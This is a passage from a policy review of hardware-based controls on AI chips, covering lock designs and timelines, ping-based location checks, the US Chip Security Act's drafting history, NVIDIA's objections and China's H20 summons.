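Petrie estimated that a firmware lock would take less than a year. The two estimates differ mostly because they are for different designs. Petrie's lock uses security features that chips already have and would resist only cheap attacks. Ansari makes the same distinction, rating cryptographic licensing as near-term if it builds on existing commercial features and as "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a government with physical access to the chips. CNAS estimated that on-chip mechanisms in general would take "months in the most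 optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

The next table shows when each version would be ready if work started in December 2026.

| Version | Time needed | Ready by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware lock (Petrie) | Under 1 year | Late 2027 |
| Hardened chips, first products (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to late 2030 |
| Hardened chips, in wide use (CNAS researchers, as Ansari reports) | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |

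Even the earliest date for wide use may be too late. CNAS warned that the need for highly effective controls could become acute in several years if AI's abilities and risks kept growing as they had in 2022 and 2023. If the need became acute before mid-2028, only the firmware lock, which is the easiest to break, could be ready in time.

Ansari worries about a different deadline. Governments can require a lock in every new advanced chip only while a few companies make nearly all of them. That opportunity will shrink as other countries build their own factories and developers learn to train models across scattered computers. The review puts the end of this period at about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. A programme that started now would finish at about the pessimistic date on the shortest schedule, and by the optimistic date even on the longest.

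CNAS noted that governments could require the security features in powerful chips and leave them unused until a danger appeared. Having the features already installed would save years in a future emergency, but until there were rules limiting their use, buyers would have to trust whoever controlled them.

These schedules all assume that somebody does the work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, roughly an eighth of what IFP's proposed prototype programme would cost. It also reports that no flexHEG project was active when the post was written, and argues that security hardware struggles to attract money because it earns little. CNAS suggested that the US government could promise chip firms continued access to certain export markets if they added the features. This would cost the public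 nothing directly and give firms a reason to start before a law forced them to.

### Location checks as a test case

Location checks are more developed than any chip lock, and specialists have studied their costs in more detail. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed them in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

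The CSET researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation. They asked whether each method produced evidence that others could verify, located chips accurately, resisted cheating and could be repeated. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks, CSET's name for the signal-delay method, passed all four tests.

They then compared the costs of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. They used so many scenarios partly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes on. One estimate puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000, but investigators don't know how many schemes they have missed. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling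 is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is hidden. The ranking of the two methods is more trustworthy than any estimate of how many chips they would catch, because it stayed the same in every scenario.

CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises the resulting advice as ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections. IAPS estimated that a software system for these checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and Ansari notes that it would need only several dozen servers. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers a wider set of methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

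The limits of location checks are more serious for an automatic lock than for an investigator. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's finding that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay matters. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. If a rule allowed chips in one country but not the other, a lock might stop a chip on the permitted side of the border, whereas an inspector could visit the building.

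The checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A company in a restricted country could rent chips that never leave a permitted data centre, and those chips would pass every location check. Voltgrid News adds that NVIDIA's tracking software uses signed reports that the company supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the older H100.

CSET's researchers want location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but do not expect the checks to prevent smuggling by themselves. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections would be especially useful for following up. The specialists therefore advise automating detection and leaving the response to people for location checks, the most mature component.

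### Warnings about power

Sastry and colleagues included hardware-based remote enforcement in their 2024 survey without recommending it, and according to Ansari, they called it "highly speculative" and "unproven". The paper has 19 authors, who warn that they differ widely over which of its mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, so a government could not fairly cite it as evidence that all 19 endorse an off-switch.

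"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" recommends that governments leave small-scale computing alone, protect privacy, periodically review which technologies they control, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control based on computing power. It also recommends using these controls only for risks that justify acting "ex ante", meaning before any harm has happened, as when pilots must qualify before they fly.

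Using a chip lock to prevent ordinary offences would be hard to justify. If a developer trained a model on copyrighted books, for example, a court could order compensation later. The case is much stronger for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because no later punishment would repair the damage. Even then, an automatic halt would be justified only if the danger would arrive before people could act.

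Some abuses would not require an official to break any rule. Ansari warns that large AI companies could influence a regulator to impose limits that mainly hurt their smaller competitors, and that controls could suppress academic and open-source research. Authoritarian governments could use the same powers against their critics. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who helped write the 2024 survey, warned in separate work that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties.

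Making halts reversible would limit the damage from mistakes but would do less to prevent deliberate abuse. A reversible halt may be more useful for coercion than destroying a company's chips, because the authority could demand a concession in return for switching them back on, and could repeat the threat later. If it destroyed the chips, it would have nothing left to offer the company. Narrow limits on who can order a halt, and for what reason, would address deliberate abuse more directly.

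Between countries, the objection is about sovereignty. A few chip-producing states, with the United States in the strongest position, would have a lasting hold over everyone who bought from them. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of a body that could disable AI chips often take as a model. The agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely, so the proposed body would have considerably more power.

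Requiring several governments to approve a halt could reduce the danger, but Ansari found that nobody had worked out how to do this in detail. Such an arrangement would also protect some countries better than others. If the United States, China and the European Union held the keys, a country with few data centres and no key would still depend on their goodwill. The review therefore argues that better engineering alone cannot settle the political objections.

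### Disagreements over facts and values

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, says that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little unless one knows who is using it. CSET's later work supports the second claim, but it does not support the first as an objection to ping-based checks, which only have to measure a chip's approximate position from time to time.

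The dispute over training models across scattered sites is harder to resolve. Ansari describes the strongest sceptical argument as that of the scholar Mueller, who holds that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require controlling distributed computing infrastructure as a whole. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. If the same methods worked for the most powerful models, authorities would have to find far more sites and rely on far more locks. Engineers could find out whether they work by measuring how much performance developers lose when they spread out a large training run.

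There is also a dispute over how much chip controls would affect political freedom. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* starts from the presumption that the proposed rules called Plan A would be a nuisance to the chip industry but would hardly change the balance between freedom and oppression. The essay compares AI chips with other products that governments already regulate heavily, and stresses that the rules would mainly cover specialised chips rather than phones and laptops. This reasonably answers the fear that every computer would need a licence, but it is less reassuring about a remote lock. A drug company that breaks the rules can usually go to court before the government closes its factory, whereas a remote lock could disable a chip before its owner got to court.

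Part of that disagreement is about facts that historians could study, such as how often governments have misused comparable powers. The rest is about values, which more data would not settle. Suppose two people agree that a lock would prevent one disaster a century and allow one serious abuse of power a decade. They could still disagree about whether to build it, because they might differ on how bad each outcome is or on whether it is worse for a government to cause harm than to fail to prevent it.

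Experts disagree less about the case for continuing research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising means of verifying what AI developers do, partly because researchers cannot yet look inside a model reliably enough to prove to others how it works. Someone could accept this and still oppose every kind of off-switch, because a chip can report what it has done without giving anyone the power to stop it.

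### Why agreement among experts is weak evidence

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because the same few people wrote many of them. Aarne helped write the CNAS report, the IAPS study of location checks and the main flexHEG report. Petrie designed two of the locks and also worked on flexHEG. Ansari relied on all this work for the ratings and the timelines. An early mistake, such as one about how quickly chip firms can add secure hardware, could therefore appear in several papers that seem to confirm each other.

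Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of published work, not a formal survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. Chip companies and intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress, so some mechanisms could be closer to use than they appear.

Readiness ratings are also limited because they describe only how close a mechanism is to working. A lock with the top rating could still regularly stop the wrong chips if its rule was bad or its licensing office was careless. The ratings do not include a false-alarm rate or the probability that an authority would abuse its power. A government would need both, among other figures, to compare the expected harm of halting chips with that of waiting.

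The timelines are also hard to check. The CNAS estimate depended on leading firms making a serious effort. If no chip has the proposed lock in January 2028, four years after the estimate, that wouldn't necessarily show the estimate was wrong, because the firms may never have tried.

A more structured exercise would ask a wider group, including chip engineers and sceptics, to estimate the chances of specific events separately. For example, they might estimate the chance that a team with $10 million could unlock 100 chips within a year. Organisers could then hire a team to try, and in later rounds give more weight to the people who predicted the result well. CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of existing AI chips, and such a prize could supply the first results.

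## The public record of governments, chipmakers and buyers

### Smuggling and the demand for tracking

Governments have so far shown more interest in tracking AI chips than in locking them, mainly because of smuggling. Export controls fail if a buyer in a permitted country can quietly pass the chips on. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the chief executive of NVIDIA, the largest seller, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips.

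Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. In June 2025 the CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached the country illegally during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together is compatible with the upper part of that range. If 450,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second on one job, they would complete 10^26 operations in about six days. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so any one buyer could do far less, but a buyer with a tenth of the chips could still finish in about two months. A new law would do little about these chips, because their owners have no reason to install tracking software or a lock.

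In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators he believed NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A seller's good faith is a weak safeguard if customers can deceive the seller. US lawmakers have spent 19 months on a bill that would require better evidence.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

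Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. Cotton's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require a location check on every advanced AI chip before it leaves the country.

Later drafts gave exporters more time and more ways to comply. A July 2025 U.S. House draft listed periodic audits among the acceptable mechanisms, so a company might satisfy the law without changing its chips. An August 2025 House amendment extended the deadline to a year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

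In May, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, expected the cost to private companies to stay below roughly $200 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive (CBO, 2026). It listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms.

Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The table compares his amendment with Cotton's bill and with the committee's version as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

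| | May 2025, Senate | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, defence amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| How strict the first requirement is | Location checks, using feasible techniques | Reliable checks for diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Reliable checks, as far as the Secretary's own recommendations support them |
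| Reports of missing chips or tampering | Exporters must report | Final rule must require reports | Final rule may require reports |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If the Secretary finds further mechanisms appropriate | "Shall" require them | "May" require them | "May" require them |

In July lawmakers moved to put this act and two other measures on China into the defence bill. Beijing objected, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

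Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's report that he first signalled his support on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act but had not yet released the package's text.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. It could still be removed. Faisal recalls that in 2025 NVIDIA lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill. The final wording could also differ from the June text, particularly where the use of "shall" or "may" affects how much freedom the Secretary has.

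Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the act is too weak. Under the committee's version, the Secretary could rely on "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knew the date of a visit could bring missing chips back for the day or move incriminating ones out. Random inspections would prevent this. Rehman also points out that if the act took effect in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be in place until December 2027. The Secretary could take until December 2028 to study better ones and until December 2030 to require them.

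### What the bill provides on disabling chips

Cotton's original bill allowed for a chip lock. It ordered the Secretary to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing such a chip to 1 per cent of its speed or stopping it. If the Secretary found such a method appropriate, he or she had to require it on exported chips within two years.

The June 2026 text no longer mentions modifying a chip's functionality, and it adds a limit that supporters cite when opponents call the act a kill-switch bill. The limit says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" do any of six things. The first is to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means a location lock.

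The amendment does not "direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one either. Critics point to the study of further mechanisms, which the June text keeps. The study must examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate for the prevention of unauthorized use", which could include a lock. After the study, the Secretary may require whatever "enhanced" mechanisms seem appropriate.

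Supporters could answer that the act defines its mechanisms mostly by what they prove, with examples such as audits, signed assurances from American companies, signal-delay checks, and other methods that show nobody has diverted the chip. A kill switch does not show where a chip is. But the definition introduces these examples with "including", which usually means a list is incomplete, so a court might accept either reading.

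The bill therefore does not order anyone to build a lock, as supporters say, but critics are right that it does not rule one out. The drafters deleted the phrase about functionality, which suggests that they were moving away from locks. But they did not add an explicit prohibition, such as a sentence beginning "The Secretary may not require", so a later Secretary has some room to require one.

Other limits matter more for the kind of enforcement described in treaty proposals. The June text would not direct the Secretary to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States, so the act offers no basis for a training limit on American developers. It also would not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A lock like Petrie's security blocks, which are part of the chip's circuits, is far from anything the drafters had in mind, but a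 lock in firmware is not.

Under the amendment, if a location check fails, the Commerce Department could also require the company to report that it cannot confirm the chip's location, after "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. The chip keeps working in the meantime. An honest owner with a broken network cable would have to repair it and perhaps file a report, while a smuggler would gain some days before officials started asking questions. That delay is usually tolerable for a rule about where chips are, but it would be much harder to accept for a rule about training runs if a run were hours from completion.

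### NVIDIA's objections and the Clipper chip

NVIDIA argued against locks in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Reber argued that a control built into every chip would be a single point of failure, because anyone who broke or stole it, including a hostile government, could use it against all the hospitals, banks and other businesses that depend on the chips. He accepted that people use phone features such as remote wiping, but said these are optional software that the owner controls.

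The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so investigators with legal permission could combine the halves and listen in. Each call would carry a short field that identified the key, and the chip at the other end would not work unless the field passed a check.

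In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long. A random forgery would pass once in 65,536 attempts on average, and a computer could make that many quickly. Users could therefore keep the strong encryption and give investigators a useless field. The government later abandoned the scheme.

Reber concluded that centralised control creates weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The flaw Blaze found also raises a different problem for advocates of chip locks. It let owners escape the government's control using only the chip they already had, though it did not let criminals listen to anyone's calls. Nobody could repair the chips already in use. A governance lock with a comparable mistake in its circuits would let the people it was meant to stop get around it unnoticed.

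Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the comparison does not apply to their bill. A location check requires the chip to sign a short message, which gives nobody access to the owner's data or control over the owner's work. The June text also states that it does not direct anyone to require mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. This reply is a strong defence of tracking, but it does not help the case for a lock, which does give somebody outside the building power over the chip.

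NVIDIA objects partly to secrecy, which a published licensing scheme could address because buyers would know about the lock before paying and outside researchers could test the design. Openness would not remove the danger of a stolen or lost key.

### What the industry called infeasible

NVIDIA's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to tracking as well as kill switches. In March 2026, the month of the unanimous committee vote, it called the tracking that the act would require "potentially infeasible".

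Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and the bill's leading Democratic sponsor in the House, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, NVIDIA had told Foster in private that the tracking requirements were technically doable. This is one lawmaker's recollection of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But on whether tracking can work, his account fits the other evidence better than the association's statement does, because engineers had already demonstrated signal-delay checks on NVIDIA's H100 and NVIDIA had its own location software.

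Both statements could be partly true if they were about different standards. Software can easily report a chip's location if the owner cooperates, but proving the location is much harder if the owner has a laboratory and a motive to cheat. The act's standard is "reliable verification". The association also commits itself to very little by saying "potentially". Lawmakers judging a future proposal for locks would be wise to ask which standard a company means when it calls something impossible.

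### NVIDIA's software becomes a condition

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free, optional service for customers. Martin describes a May 2026 sales pitch in which NVIDIA presented the software mainly as a convenience for operators. NVIDIA also published the software as open source, so customers could inspect what it did.

The choice has since narrowed. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November NVIDIA announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States but, according to Voltgrid News, gave no start date. The company also still visits customers' sites to check that chips are there.

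This weakens one of Reber's distinctions. He contrasted hardware controls with optional software in the owner's hands, but for these customers the software will no longer be optional. The distinction between monitoring chips and stopping them still holds, because Fleet Intelligence does not switch chips off. NVIDIA can punish a customer who refuses through commercial means, such as withholding partner status or future chips. Like the expiring licence, these penalties require the customer to keep NVIDIA's approval, but they take effect at the next purchase, and chips already installed keep working.

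Resellers have been cautious rather than hostile. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He meant mostly the Commerce Department's new licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. He said his company would willingly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy.

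### China's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. NVIDIA had made the H20 less powerful than its other chips to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI specialists had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either feature. NVIDIA denied that it did, and Reber's post appeared five days later.

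The summons came less than three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, when no law required any company to track chips. A proposal and some technical papers were enough to give a foreign government grounds for suspicion, or at least a useful argument. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator had a reason to press NVIDIA whatever it believed about backdoors. The public record does not show how much of its concern was sincere.

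NVIDIA could not easily have proved its innocence. An inspector cannot rule out a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors by reading its documentation, and sampling a few chips does not reveal what firmware the manufacturer will release next year. Petrie's firmware lock would arrive as an ordinary signed update. A buyer who accepts that no switch exists today must still trust NVIDIA, and the government that regulates it, with future updates.

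A promise that any halt would be reversible gives little reassurance to a buyer in this position. The Chinese regulator was worried about a deliberate act by a rival state, and that state would also decide when to end the halt.

Suppose a buyer expects a 1 per cent chance each year of a mistaken halt that lasts two days, and a 2 per cent chance of a political one that lasts a year. These figures are invented. The expected losses are

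0.01 × 2 = 0.02 days a year from mistakes, and

0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days a year from political halts.

Releasing wrongly stopped chips within an hour would remove nearly all of the smaller number but would not change the larger one. The buyer's expected loss would fall by less than half a per cent.

Safeguards that limit the authoriser's choice would address more of the concern. Examples from the flexHEG designs are a baseline of permitted work that nobody can revoke, and a rule that any one of several governments can renew a licence. If China held one of the renewal keys, the United States could not stop China's chips on its own. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this for export controls, since China could then license every smuggled chip. Agreement is more plausible in a treaty that limited both countries, where each would want the other's chips under some restraint.

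### An order to stop a model

A separate US bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI models to be throttled or shut down in an emergency. Officials would make the decision, and the order would apply to a model rather than the chips that run it.

| | What triggers a response | Who decides on a halt | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence lock | An expired or used-up licence | Nobody at the time; people issue or refuse licences beforehand | All or nearly all work on the chip |
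| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | A failed check on a chip's whereabouts | The text orders no halt | Nothing |
| Homeland Security bill, July 2026 | An order from the department | Officials | A particular AI model |

Targeting the model can make the response narrower. If a company runs a dangerous model and a harmless one in the same data centre, an order can stop the dangerous one and leave the other serving customers, whereas a lock that counts operations cannot distinguish between them. Officials can also base an order on evidence that a chip cannot detect, such as safety test results or a report of misuse. If they were wrong, they can withdraw the order, and the company can load the model again.

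An order from an American department would be slower than a chip that halts itself, but the bigger limitation is that the department can only enforce it against companies it can find and fine. The order wouldn't stop someone from running a stolen copy of a model on smuggled chips abroad. A chip lock would be most useful in that case, but only if the smuggled chips had one.

### Whether locks would drive buyers away

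Opponents of chip controls predict that buyers will switch to other suppliers if American chips come with locks. No locked AI chip is on sale, so the evidence comes from other restrictions and other products, and it is mixed.

Chinese buyers did not abandon NVIDIA after the summons. Faisal reports that the company took in $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China, although it had told investors to expect no revenue there. Other buyers have gone to more trouble, using smugglers to get NVIDIA's best chips. These buyers evidently valued the chips more than they feared a hidden switch. But they may have believed NVIDIA's denial, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat a lock that everyone knew was there.

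Restrictive terms of sale have upset some buyers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that NVIDIA told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One reaction was that the rule "will definitely hurt business". But this rule makes a provider give up some customers, which a lock would not necessarily do, and the complaint does not show that buyers cancelled orders.

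In the Ugandan loan trial, the lock reduced take-up by seven percentage points. A similar fall in chip sales would hurt NVIDIA, but most of the market would remain. But households deciding on a small loan are a poor guide to how a government would choose the chips its AI industry depends on, and a government might refuse even a small amount of foreign control.

Supporters make the opposite prediction. Cotton's bill included the hope that security mechanisms would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to friendly countries. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the act, expected it to make export controls more effective. Rudometkin's willingness to install tracking software in return for approval is a small piece of evidence for their view. It suggests that buyers compare a restricted chip with what they could otherwise get. Many will accept the restriction if they otherwise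 can't get an NVIDIA chip, but fewer will if a rival sells an unrestricted chip that is nearly as good.

Congress seems to take the risk of lost sales seriously but not to treat it as decisive. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures moving alongside the Chip Security Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would send those buyers to other suppliers more surely than any lock on the chips would. Lawmakers have been more protective of customers in other countries. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary waive its requirements, but only after finding that they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, that they harmed national security, and that existing powers could not solve the problem. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

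The same text would create some of the missing evidence. The Secretary would have to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year, and could set different security requirements for different regions. If sales fell further where the requirements were stricter, after allowing for differences in price and local politics, that would be evidence that buyers object to tracking. A lock would still need its own trial, because a buyer who accepts location reporting may object strongly to someone else being able to turn the chip off.
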